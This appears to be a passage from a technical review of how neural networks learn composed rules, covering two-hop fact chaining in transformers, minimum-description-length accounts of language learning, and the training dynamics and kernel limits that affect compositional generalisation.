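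Wang and colleagues also tried a task that combines two facts without chaining them. The network learned people's ages and had to identify the older of two people. It could look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers and compare them in the upper layers. After extended training, it succeeded even with reserved facts, which shows that a transformer can combine facts it has only encountered separately if neither look-up depends on the other.

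In the most direct test, the team made the network's first four layers and last four layers share the same weights, so any fact stored in the lower half was also available in the upper half. Accuracy on chained questions about reserved facts then rose, though much more slowly than on other unseen questions. This is strong evidence that the original failure came from where the facts were stored.

### Longer chains

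Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, extended the task to three and four steps. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on invented facts about 500 people in five groups of 100. Each person had 20 relations, such as teacher or instructor, all leading to people in the next group. Every question started from someone in the first group, so there were 100 × 20² = 40,000 possible two-step questions, and each further step multiplied that number by 20.

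The training data contained all the one-step facts and a sample of questions. The team increased the sample in stages until the network answered more than 80% of unseen questions correctly:

| Steps | Possible questions | Smallest successful sample tested | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

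With enough questions, the network scored close to 100% at every length, but each extra step required about ten times as many. Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential. Their results fit that description, but the exact rate is uncertain because they tested only three chain lengths and widely spaced sample sizes.

The network needed the extra data mainly because there were so many combinations of relations. When the team allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps of a four-step question, 20,000 examples were enough, even though the network still had to chain four facts. The number of examples needed rose quickly as the team allowed more relations.

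The order of the examples also made a large difference. When the network learned two-step questions first and the team then added three-step and four-step ones, it needed only 100,000 four-step questions instead of 2 million. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start did not reduce how many four-step questions it needed. The design, facts and rules were the same in both cases, so the difference was clearly an effect of reachability. Early in training, the network built the look-up for the first step in its lower layers, and later stages could add to it. Without the easier stage, it had to develop the whole chain before any part of it helped.

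The finished four-step network worked through the chain from bottom to top. Replacing information about the first bridge had the greatest effect in the first layer, and replacing information about the second mattered mainly in the second and third layers. This suggests that longer chains need deeper networks. Yao and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of layers L needed for k steps:

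L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits used to store each internal value, d is the number of values at each position, and H is the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that the network's attention pattern does not depend on the person in the question, and it applies to the most difficult sets of relations. For a network of this size with 16-bit values, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the formula would require a second layer only for chains of more than a million steps. The theorem shows that depth must eventually grow as chains get longer if everything else stays fixed, but only the experiments suggest that depth matters for chains of four steps.

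### Facts added by fine-tuning

Small networks trained on artificial facts may be a poor guide to large language models, which have already been trained on vast amounts of text. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) therefore taught new facts to existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). They first reported that models could combine new facts that appeared together in training or in the prompt, but completely failed otherwise. The revised paper, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, also describes a case in which models combine facts learned separately.

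The example of Russ and Hay comes from the main experiment, which had 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the models learned both facts and the answer to the two-step question. For the other 243, they learned only the separate facts. The models could recall these facts and did well on two-step questions when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer directly.

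To store the facts in the right order, the team then trained only the lower layers of Llama 3 on the marriages and only higher layers on the birthplaces, before training all the layers on two-step questions. The models still answered at close to chance level. Even a random arrangement of the facts would have put about half the chains in the right order, which suggests that order was not the only problem. Rewarding the model for representing the bridge internally did not help either, as it learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones.

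The models had some success when only one of the facts was new. For example, the team taught Llama 3 that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model already knew who created Scala. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly without writing any steps, which it could not have done by memory or association alone. It recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, so it often failed to combine facts it knew.

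*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) offers an explanation for these failures. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that someone has become a citizen of Japan. The model learns to produce the word "Japan", but mostly through changes to layers near the output. To answer a question about the head of state of that person's country, the model has to identify the country earlier, in its middle layers, where the internal state still resembles the one for the old country.

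Shi tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on such questions. They answered 51–54% correctly using their original knowledge, but only 30% after ordinary fine-tuning changed the first fact. Shi then took the internal state that the unmodified model produces on reading "This is about Japan" and inserted it where the fine-tuned model should have represented the country. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised one model's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to 54–55%. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated one did not have this effect. The model could therefore still perform the second step when it received a usable representation of the country.

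Shi also developed a training method that adds a penalty for an unusable bridge:

penalty = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

In this formula, h is the model's internal state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e is the original model's state at "Japan" in a neutral sentence. The penalty is zero when the two are identical. A second penalty keeps facts about other people unchanged. With this method, the models answered 62–71% of the two-step questions correctly, although fine-tuning included no two-step examples. The result comes from one preprint. It doesn't show that the models could combine two new facts, because they had already learned the second one.

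### What current models can do

Recent models can handle longer chains than these experiments suggest. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts, most of them questions that chain several facts. He asked for immediate answers and checked that neither model had produced hidden reasoning text. One question asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the one who gave Belgrade's airport its name, and Subramani made the chain longer by describing Belgrade less directly:

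| How the question identifies Belgrade | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage chains of four or five steps that include some fairly rare facts, compared with two or three steps for Sol. He made up many of the questions, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. However, he calls the study unsystematic, and a model might sometimes skip a step by association.

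*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* also reports a large improvement. Astra scored 100% on a look-up task with up to ten steps, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%. This is evidence of better chaining, but not necessarily of better recall, because the post doesn't specify whether the prompt supplied the facts.

OpenAI's Astra model may benefit from a design similar to the shared layers in Wang and colleagues' experiment. In a looped transformer, information passes through some of the same layers more than once, so the model can find a bridge on one pass and look up a stored fact about it on the next. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes reports that Astra works this way, and cites OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company had limited its use of looping.

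Subramani suspects that looping explains much of the improvement, while OpenAI attributes it to Astra's greater general intelligence. Raschka points out that a larger ordinary model can also do more computation before it produces a word. Comparing Astra with Sol cannot show how much of the improvement comes from looping, because the two models may differ in many other ways. Testing that would require two models trained on the same data, one with looping and one without.

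### Preference, storage or too few examples

Wang and colleagues' networks memorised two-step answers before switching to composition late in training, although composition needed only about a quarter as much storage. This gives some support to a preference for direct rules. The small networks that Johnston and colleagues trained with only four relations never got beyond memorisation. But because Wang and colleagues' networks did eventually switch, any such preference concerns which solution gradient descent finds first.

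A preference for direct rules cannot explain the failures on reserved facts. The training data contained no two-step answers based on those facts, so the network had no direct rule to prefer. It failed because it had neither memorized the answers nor composed them from the facts.

The storage explanation accounts for this failure, and the effect of sharing weights between layers largely confirms it. It explains less well why Balesni and colleagues' models failed even after the team trained different layers on the two kinds of fact. Shi's experiments suggest that a model can contain a fact that the next step still cannot use, because fine-tuning has not changed the state that the next step uses. The order of the training questions also mattered in Yao and colleagues' experiments, although changing it did not affect how many layers the network had or how many facts it needed to store.

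Too little training on composition probably contributed to the failures in the Russ and Hay experiment. Each chain had its own people, and the training data included only one two-step question for every two facts. By Wang and colleagues' count, memorising those 450 answers takes as many extra entries as composition, which needs a second copy of each of the 450 birthplaces. The test chains also used facts that had never been composed in training, and Wang and colleagues' networks scored zero under the same condition. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* acknowledges that its mix of examples may have done too little to make the models compose.

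More two-step examples do not always help. Shi tested a method that adds practice questions written by another language model. Models trained this way scored 27–34% on the questions about changed facts, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. The models could already compose many of the original facts, so they may not have needed more practice at composition in general.

How much training a network needs also depends on how it stores facts. When an ordinary transformer is trained from scratch, two-step questions about one person's boss do not help it store who another person's boss is in its upper layers. If the layers share their weights, both steps use the same stored facts, and a network that has learned to chain some of them can eventually chain the rest.

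## The network with the shortest description and the network that training finds

In the cases so far, researchers trained a network in the usual way and then tested whether it had learned the rule with the shortest description. Other researchers work out what a learner would acquire if it looked for the shortest description, and compare that with what ordinary training produces.

### Chomsky's evaluation measure

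In *The Sound Pattern of English* (1968), Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle proposed that children use an evaluation measure to choose between grammars. Under this measure, if two grammars can both produce the forms a child has heard, the child prefers the shorter one. *Approaching explanatory adequacy in phonology using Minimum Description Length* (Rasin, Berger and colleagues, 2021) uses a French example to show where this works and where it fails.

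French speakers can drop an l or r at the end of a word if it follows a consonant such as b or t. "Table" can be pronounced "tabl" or "tab", and "quatre" ("four") can be pronounced "katr" or "kat". They cannot drop the r of "gare" ("station"), which follows a vowel. A child might begin by storing both forms of every word that has two. Once there are enough pairs, storing only the full forms and a rule for dropping l and r gives a shorter description.

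However, a rule that lets speakers drop these sounds anywhere is shorter than one that also specifies where. Both rules can produce everything the child has heard, so the child would choose the shorter one, wrongly accept "ga" for "gare", and never hear a sentence that contradicts it. The Subset Principle avoids this error but would make the child reject correct short forms. A child who had heard "sable" ("sand") only in full would have to treat "sab" as impossible, no matter how many similar words had a short form.

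### Counting the data as well as the grammar

The minimum description length principle avoids both errors because the total it minimises also includes the cost of describing what the child has heard:

|G| + |D:G|

Here |G| is the length in bits of the grammar G, including its stored words, and |D:G| is the length in bits of the data D when encoded using that grammar. The second term equals −log₂ p(D | G), so it grows as the grammar allows more possibilities.

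Suppose a child knows ten words like "table", with four sounds each, and ten like "gare", with three. Each stored sound and each symbol in a rule takes 5 bits. The child hears every word four times, and speakers drop the last sound of words like "table" half the time. Whenever a grammar allows both a full and a short form, specifying which one the speaker used takes 1 bit. Identifying the word takes the same number of bits under every grammar, so the table leaves those bits out.

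| Grammar | Stored words | Rule | Choices in the data | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store both forms | 500 | 0 | 40 | 540 |
| Drop l or r anywhere | 350 | 15 | 80 | 445 |
| Drop l or r at the end of a word, after b, t and similar consonants | 350 | 25 | 40 | 415 |

The rule in the second row takes 15 bits to state and saves 150 bits of storage. Specifying where it applies takes another 10 bits and saves 1 bit each time the child hears a word like "gare", so after ten such words the restriction has saved as many bits as it added. Chomsky and Halle's measure does not count the choices in the data, so the unrestricted rule has the shorter description under it, at 365 bits to 375.

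This calculation measures how much evidence should make a child give up a broad rule, which Biberauer and Roberts's principles don't do. It also suggests how a child who treats English subjects as optional could recover. If subjects are optional, the description of each sentence with a subject must record the choice to include it, and a grammar with obligatory subjects doesn't need that extra information.

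As with any description length, the totals depend on how the grammar is written down. In an example from de Marcken's *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* (1996), a learner must find words in "themanonthemoon". Spelling out the string letter by letter takes 42 bits, storing "the" as a word takes 40, and storing the entire string as one word takes 48. The best grammar is only 2 bits shorter than the next best, so a slightly different code could change the result, and de Marcken describes the principle of choosing the shortest description as only a heuristic.

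### From an ideal learner to particular rules

Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, studied a learner that always finds the shortest computer program able to reproduce its input. They proved that, with enough input, it could learn a language from sentences alone, without corrections. If a grammar allows a construction that never occurs, the absence of that construction counts as evidence against the grammar. But no computer can carry out this learner's calculations in general, and the proof allows the learner unlimited input. As Chater and Vitányi acknowledge, the result shows that the input contains the necessary information, but it does not show that children can extract it.

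In *The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition*, Hsu and Chater (2010) estimated how much input a learner would need for 19 English constructions. One involves "wanna", which can replace "want to" in "Which team do you want to beat?" but not in "Which team do you want to win?" They compared learning such a restriction to buying an expensive but efficient appliance. The restriction makes the grammar longer, but each occurrence of the construction then takes a slightly shorter description. For some restrictions, these savings exceeded the added length after a fairly small amount of English, while others seemed to require information beyond the statistics of the language.

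These estimates depend on how the researcher words the rule. If the restriction on "wanna" is part of a more general rule, many more sentences provide evidence for it. Hsu and Chater compared only two grammars for each construction, because searching all possible grammars of a natural language would be impractical. Their method can show that the correct grammar is the better of the two, but not how a child would find it.

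The program that Rasin and colleagues developed does search for a grammar. From small artificial samples, it works out the stored forms of words, their endings, and the sound rules and their order. *On Evaluation Metrics in Optimality Theory* (Rasin and Katzir, 2016) presents a comparable learner for grammars made of constraints. This learner finds, for instance, that French speakers can drop the l in "table" but not in "parle" ("speak"). The principle can therefore work with either kind of grammar, though each needs its own code.

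### Searching for the shortest network

In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) applied the same formula to small recurrent networks. The first term became the number of bits needed to list a network's units, connections and weights. They wrote each weight as a fraction, using about 2 log₂ n bits for a whole number n. A weight of 1/10 takes about 12 bits, while the smaller weight 0.0123, or 123/10,000, takes about 45.

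Gradient descent cannot minimise this total, because a tiny change in a weight can make its fraction much longer or shorter, so there is no smooth slope to follow. The team used a genetic algorithm instead. It started with 125,000 random networks and repeatedly replaced poorly scoring ones with altered copies of better ones. These changes could alter a weight, or add or remove a unit or connection.

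Most of the test languages require counting. Each string in the language aⁿbⁿ has n a's followed by n b's, so once the first b appears, a network that has counted the a's can predict the rest. The larger training set had 500 strings with at most 22 a's each, and the test used the next 1,001 values of n. The search found a network with a single counting unit, whose value goes up by one for each a and down by one for each b. When the count reaches zero, the network predicts the end of the string. The team proved that this works for every n.

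With 500 training strings, the search also found networks that made no errors on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, aⁿb²ⁿ and aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ. For the last language, the network used a single counter for both n and m, since only their sum determines the number of c's.

The team also trained standard recurrent networks by gradient descent in 84 configurations, and none correctly predicted every test string in any of these languages. The best accuracy on aⁿbⁿ was 99.8%, but a network that never stopped predicting b would score about the same. The test strings contain more than 500 b's on average, and such a network would be wrong only at the end of each string.

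The genetic search failed too, on a language called Dyck-2. Its strings contain correctly nested round and square brackets, such as "[()]" but not "[(])". A network has to remember which bracket to close next, so it needs a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. The search ended with an imperfect network whose total description length was 148,497 bits, longer than the 147,804 bits of a network with a stack that the team built by hand. Lan and colleagues suggest that a stack may work only when it is complete, in which case partial versions would not score well enough to survive the search. Yao and colleagues' transformers had a similar problem with four-step questions until easier questions made the first parts of the chain useful.

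### A perfect network under ordinary objectives

Standard networks could fail to count because gradient descent does not find the exact solution, or because the exact solution does not score best on the usual objectives, the quantities that training tries to reduce. To test the second possibility, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024, *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*) built an LSTM for aⁿbⁿ by hand. Its memory holds the number of a's minus the number of b's, which gives the right answer for every n.

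They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the initial weights and the methods for preventing overfitting. They selected the network with the lowest error on a separate set of strings. On strings with up to 1,500 a's, its accuracy was 77.3%. Its training strings had at most 21 a's, but it counted correctly up to 72, so it had done more than memorize them. At 73 a's, its count had drifted enough that it accepted a string with one b missing.

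The team compared the two networks under several objectives, including the average error on the training strings. Two others added a penalty for large weights. The L1 penalty is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty, which is closely related to weight decay, is λ times the sum of their squares. The table gives the lowest score at or near each network, and lower is better.

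| Objective | Hand-built network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Error only | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Error + L1, λ = 0.1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| Error + L2, λ = 0.1 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Training error cannot distinguish the two networks. Another network, trained without early stopping, reached a slightly lower error of 0.357 but was only 65% accurate. The training strings are a random sample, and a network can lower its error by fitting accidental frequencies in that sample instead of counting better.

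The weight penalties give the perfect network a much worse score. It uses weights of 127 and above to keep its count from drifting, and a weight of 127 adds 16,129λ to the L2 penalty. But 127 is short to write down because it is a whole number, while the trained network's weights are smaller but have many digits. The two networks' errors are almost equal, so even a much weaker penalty would favour the trained network.

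Lan and colleagues could examine only small regions around the two networks, so another perfect network might have smaller weights and a better L2 score, though they think this unlikely. Their conclusion agrees with a 2023 proof by Nadine El-Naggar and others that, in a simpler recurrent network, exact counting does not minimise the common measures of error.

Small weights go with short descriptions on some tasks but not on others. Weight decay helped Wang and colleagues' networks switch to composition, which needed less storage. But for an LSTM that counts exactly, a similar penalty works against the rule with the short description.

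### Starting from the right answer

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started from perfect or nearly perfect networks and checked whether further optimisation would preserve them. Their six languages included Dyck-2, nested addition formulas, and a fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs chase dogs". They ran the same genetic search with each of four objectives: description length, error with L1 regularisation, error with L2 regularisation, and error alone with a cap on network size. Differences between the results therefore come mainly from the objective.

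When the search could change only the weights, minimizing description length kept the test error within 0.8% of the best possible value in every language. With L2, the error was 11% above that value for Dyck-2 and 39% above it for the English fragment. The objective made almost no difference for aⁿbⁿ, where all four results were within 0.2%.

When the search could also change the units and connections, minimizing description length did not always preserve the perfect network. For Dyck-2, the search replaced the perfect network, which took 579 bits to describe, with one that took 327. The smaller network needed only 9 more bits to describe the training data, so its total was much lower, but its test error was 2% above the best possible value. With this amount of data, minimizing description length itself favors an imperfect network. More data should eventually favor the perfect network, because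 its extra size is fixed while its advantage in describing the data grows with every string.

Abudy and colleagues then used gradient descent to train networks on three of the languages, starting from networks already at or close to the optimum. Dyck-1 has only one kind of bracket, so counting is enough. The table shows how far the test error exceeded the best possible value.

| Language | Before training | Error only | With L1 | With L2 |
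|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Dyck-1 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Every objective moved the networks away from the solution, but most of the changes were small, and each figure comes from one run. A small change can still reflect a large failure, because the test weighted strings by how often they occur. In aⁿbⁿ, only about one string in 1,800 has more than 21 a's, so a network could lose the ability to count long strings with almost no effect on this measure.

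### A wrong objective or a failed search

We can tell whether the search or the objective failed by using the same objective to score a known short solution and the solution that training found. If the short solution scores better, the search failed to reach it, as happened with Dyck-2 in the genetic search by Lan and colleagues. If the other solution scores as well or better, the objective doesn't favor the short one, as happened with the LSTMs under L1 and L2. A better search would not have helped those LSTMs and might have led even further from exact counting.

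The same distinction applies to earlier cases. Nazarov and Pater's four unsuccessful runs were failures of search, since a grammar with a lower error existed. The objective was the problem when Wang and colleagues' networks could not chain facts that had appeared only on their own, because even a perfect search could reach the lowest training error without storing those facts twice.

Each failure limits what acquisition principles can predict about gradient descent. When the search fails, a principle such as Feature Economy may correctly identify the best solution but not predict whether training can reach it. To predict that, we would also need to know whether each step towards the rule improves the score by itself. This suggests that gradient descent should learn a composed rule more easily when its parts are useful on their own.

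A wrong objective is a more basic problem, because training then does not reduce the quantity that the principle is about. A rule's length would predict what a network learns only when shorter rules also happened to have lower training error and smaller weights. Gradient descent could still arrive at short rules for other reasons, such as a bias in its starting weights. Abudy and colleagues suggest that it sometimes succeeds because optimisation is incomplete, since a network that fully minimised its training error would overfit. If so, the rule a network learns depends on where training stops as well as on the objective.

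A penalty closer to description length might make these principles better predictors. In 1994, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed searching for networks whose error stays about the same when their weights change slightly. Such weights don't have to be exact, so they take fewer digits to write down. Lan and colleagues doubt that this or any other existing substitute for description length fully prevents a network from storing accidental details in small but very precise weights.

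### Is a good approximation enough?

One reply is that an exact solution hardly matters if larger networks and more data give a close approximation. This is a strong reply for average performance. The best trained LSTM matched the perfect one's training error to three digits and made no mistakes on strings more than three times as long as any it had seen. Most people also couldn't hear the difference between 73 b's and 72.

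Abudy and colleagues answer that people make such mistakes because their attention and memory are limited. Someone who knows the rule can slow down and count. A network that applies the right rule with some noise also differs from one that has learned a different rule, even if both have the same average error. The LSTM's failure at 73 falls between these two cases, because the network counted but its counter drifted.

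More data of the same kind would help only slowly. Each additional a makes a string 30% less common in these samples, so a learner would need well over 100 billion strings before it could expect to see one with 73 a's. A smaller sample chosen to include long strings would be much more informative.

There is little evidence on larger networks. Lan and colleagues trained standard networks with up to 128 memory units. The best usually had 2 or 4, though the best for Dyck-2 had 128. All of these networks are tiny compared with current language models, and none of the three network studies tested transformers. Abudy and colleagues expect minimising description length to help transformers too, but this would first require a version of the objective that gradient descent can minimise, or a much faster search method.

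## Why gradient descent favours some composed rules and misses others

A weight in a composed rule may have almost no effect on the loss until the rest of the rule works, so gradient descent can change it only slowly early in training.

### A direct weight and a two-step product

A small calculation, made up for this report, shows the consequence. A model with three weights outputs w + ab. The weight w is a direct route to the output, while a and b form a two-step route in which b multiplies the result of a. The output has to reach a target s. At the start, w = 0 and a = b = ε, where ε is small.

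Let r = s − w − ab be the remaining error. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reduces r²/2 by changing the weights at these rates:

- dw/dt = r
- da/dt = rb
- db/dt = ra

Since a and b start equal, they stay equal, so da/dt = ra = a × dw/dt. The logarithm of a therefore rises at the same rate as w, which gives a = ε exp(w) and ab = ε² exp(2w). Training ends when w + ε² exp(2w) = s.

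| Starting value ε | Target s | Final direct weight w | Final product ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 5.37 | 4.63 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

For each unit that w gains, the product gains 2ab, so the product grows more slowly than w until the product reaches 0.5. When ε = 0.01, w is about 4.26 by then. With a target of 1, no error is left to correct by that point, so the direct weight contributes nearly all of the output. A target of 10 leaves enough error for the product to catch up, and a larger starting value lets the product reach 0.5 sooner. Because the direct weight and the product can produce exactly the same outputs, only the starting point and the size of the target determine how much each contributes.

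In real tasks, many inputs share the parts of a composed rule, and each input adds to the gradient on those parts. Suppose ten inputs have a target of 1, and each has its own direct weight w but all share a and b. The product ab is then ε² exp(20w), and with ε = 0.01 it ends at 0.57, compared with 0.001 for one input. With 100 inputs it ends at 0.95. This gain comes from sharing, so a single shared weight would benefit in the same way. In the invented world of 1,000 people, the fact that Ann is Bob's mother is the first step in 20 two-step questions, whereas an entry in the table of answers is used for only one.

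### Stronger patterns come first

Without the direct weight, the product would rise along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then quickly. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the equations for this kind of learning in deep linear networks. The units of these networks add up their inputs without applying a curve or threshold, so a network with two layers of weights can represent only what a network with one layer can. Any difference in what the two networks learn first must therefore come from how easily gradient descent reaches each rule.

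The networks learn which properties belong to which living things, for example that a canary can fly. Saxe and colleagues break the training data down into separate patterns, each of which links a group of items to a group of properties. One pattern separates animals from plants, and another separates birds from fish. A pattern's strength s measures how much of the data it accounts for. If the network starts with a small value δ for each pattern, the time it needs to learn one is roughly:

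- with two layers of weights, (τ/s) × ln(s/δ)
- with one layer, τ × ln(s/δ)

Time is measured in units of τ. With δ = 0.001, the deeper network learns a pattern of strength 2 in 3.8 units and one of strength 1 in 6.9. The shallow network takes 7.6 units for the stronger pattern and 6.9 for the weaker, so it learns both at about the same time.

Broad distinctions usually account for more of the data than fine ones, so the deeper network learns them first and makes temporary errors along the way. After it has separated animals from plants, but before it has separated birds from fish, it partly predicts that a salmon can fly. The training data never support this, and the shallow network never makes such errors. Saxe and colleagues compare them to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

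The order resembles the learning path of Biberauer and Roberts, in which a child starts with a broad rule and then narrows it. However, the network learns a broad pattern first only if it accounts for more of the data, regardless of how many features it takes to state. If mid-level categories differ sharply enough from each other, the network learns them before the broader ones.

Small initial weights favour the direct route in the calculation with w + ab and in Ali's mathematical model, but in the experiments of Zhang, Lin and colleagues, the transformers that composed were those with small initial weights. The formulas above suggest one possible reason. A transformer has no single direct weight, so memorised answers also pass through several layers. Small initial weights therefore delay both routes, and they delay the weaker pattern more. In the example above, the gap between the two patterns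 is 3.1 units when δ = 0.001 and 6.6 units when δ is one millionth. If many inputs share the parts of the composed rule, its pattern is stronger and the delay favours it. However, linear networks are much simpler than transformers, and the smallest initial weights did not work best in Ali's experiments.

### When the facts determine a rule

A network may fail to compose because it learns slowly or because its training data do not determine the composed rule. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) separates these two causes for linear networks that learn relations between invented entities.

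The network represents each entity as a position and each relation as a displacement, like an arrow on a map. It learns that relation x leads from A to B by adjusting the positions and displacement until A + x = B. In the invented worlds, a step of x followed by a step of y always leads to the same place as one step of z, so z = x + y. The network has to learn this law from facts about individual entities.

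Suppose the training facts are A + x = B, B + y = C and A + z = C. The first two give A + x + y = C, and comparing this with the third gives z = x + y. The facts therefore determine this law, although it is not one of them. If the third fact is instead D + z = F, where D and F appear in no other fact, the network can fit all three facts with any displacement for z, because nothing else constrains the positions of D and F. Further training on the same facts cannot determine whether z = x + y.

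Rydel's general test likewise represents every fact as an equation and checks whether some combination of these equations implies the law. If one does, how quickly the law becomes reliable depends on how strongly the facts constrain that combination.

In one experiment, networks first learned facts that left a law undetermined. Rydel then added a single linking fact, equivalent to A + z = C, and continued training for 2,000 passes through the data. Networks with two or three layers of weights answered all the withheld questions about the law correctly, while identical networks without the linking fact answered about 3% correctly. Networks with one layer answered 77% correctly with the linking fact and 11% without it.

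In another experiment, one linking fact connected two groups of entities that the networks had learned separately. Before learning this fact, the networks answered at most one of 80 questions across the groups, but afterwards they eventually answered nearly all of them. Most networks temporarily lost at least one fact they had already learned, because they had to move a whole group of entities into place, but almost all recovered.

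Depth had a different effect here than in Saxe and colleagues' networks. Among 16 laws the facts did determine, the slowest took 5.4 times as long to learn as the fastest in networks with one layer, but only 1.2 times as long in networks with three. Rydel's facts overlap, so they constrain some combinations much more than others even without depth, whereas Saxe and colleagues assume the inputs are uncorrelated. The effect of depth on the gap between easy and hard rules therefore depends on the data.

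The theory predicted the timing in these networks almost exactly, but it comes from one preprint and covers only relations that behave like displacements. Motherhood does not, because no single displacement leads from every person to their mother. The distinction still applies to the reserved facts in the two-step experiments, because the training data did not determine the second copies of those facts.

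### Networks that only adjust their final weights

Very wide networks and networks with large initial weights change their internal representations little during training. Researchers approximate them with kernel models, which base each prediction on how similar a new input is to the training examples.

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, studied kernel models whose inputs consist of separate components, such as a shape and a colour. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components match. They proved that such a model can only add up values, one for each component and one for each combination of components that occurred in training. For an input with two components, the output is:

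- for a pair seen in training, f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)
- for a new pair, f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

The third term lets the model memorise any training set, but it is no help with new pairs. Suppose the model has to learn that A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and to give a positive output when two items belong together. Training includes pairs such as A with B and B with C, but leaves out the following four:

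- A with C and D with F, which should both be positive
- A with F and D with C, which should both be negative

The outputs for the first two pairs sum to f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F). The outputs for the other two have the same sum, so it would have to be both positive and negative. The model therefore cannot get all four pairs right, however much it trains on the others. It can, however, learn an ordering, where A > B and B > C imply A > C, because it only has to give each item a rank and subtract one rank from the other.

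This limit explains why some tasks that seem to require composition are easier than others. A network can solve the arithmetic task of Zhang and colleagues without composing because the task is additive, whereas grouping items by a chain of matches is not additive.

Even on additive tasks, a kernel model may give too much weight to memorised combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. In one example, the model learns to add two numbers between −4 and 4 but sees only pairs that contain a zero. Its answers to new pairs are then too small by a constant factor m:

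m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

p is the number of values that the training data pair with every other value, and S measures how strongly the network's representation reflects single components, with a maximum of 0.5. In this example, p = 1. With S = 0.4, m is 0.67, so the model gives about 2.7 for 3 + 1. If training includes every pair containing −1, 0 or 1, m rises to 0.86. m reaches 1 only when the representation contains nothing specific to the pair.

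Models can also fail by learning a shortcut. In this task, a context signal indicates which of two features determines the category. The hardest version leaves out of training every input in which the first feature points to category 2 and the second to category 1. On the remaining inputs, guessing category 1 in the first context and category 2 in the second is right two times out of three. Some models learn this guess and memorise the exceptions, but the guess is always wrong on the inputs left out.

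Lippl and Stachenfeld found both problems in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers that they trained on images. These networks did worse than chance on the hardest version of the context task. The theory therefore applies beyond kernel models, but the team tested deep networks only on tasks that additive models can solve in principle. The proof does not rule out that deep networks could escape the limit on grouping by changing their internal representations.

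### Rules arranged in a tree

Language and images have parts within parts, so a learner has to apply rules to the results of other rules at several levels. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studies how much data this takes, using a family of artificial grammars called the Random Hierarchy Model. A class label expands into a short sequence of hidden symbols, each hidden symbol expands into a sequence at the next level, and so on for L levels until only visible symbols remain. Every level has v symbols, and each hidden symbol has m possible expansions. No two symbols share an expansion.

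A network can classify a string from the bottom up by replacing each group of visible symbols with its hidden symbol, then repeating this at each level. It first has to discover which groups are interchangeable. Groups with the same hidden symbol have the same correlation with the label, so a network can identify them once it has enough data to distinguish these correlations from chance. The correlations weaken with every level between the group and the label. When all expansions are equally common, the network needs about v × m^L examples.

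With 32 symbols, 8 expansions of length two per symbol, and 4 levels, this comes to about 131,000 examples. The grammar generates about 10¹⁵ different strings, too many for a table of answers to be practical. Gradient descent can find the composed solution here because learning the lowest rules improves the predictions before the network has learned the higher ones. If some expansions at one level are much more common than others, the network learns the common ones first, and its error falls gradually.

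Networks that predict the next symbol also learn in stages. In Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, transformers used only nearby symbols when the training set was small and used more distant ones as it grew, because correlations between distant symbols are weaker and take more data to detect. The error fell in steps, each corresponding to a deeper level of the tree. In a related result, transformers trained on Shakespeare and Wikipedia stopped improving at a smaller training set size when they were given less preceding text.

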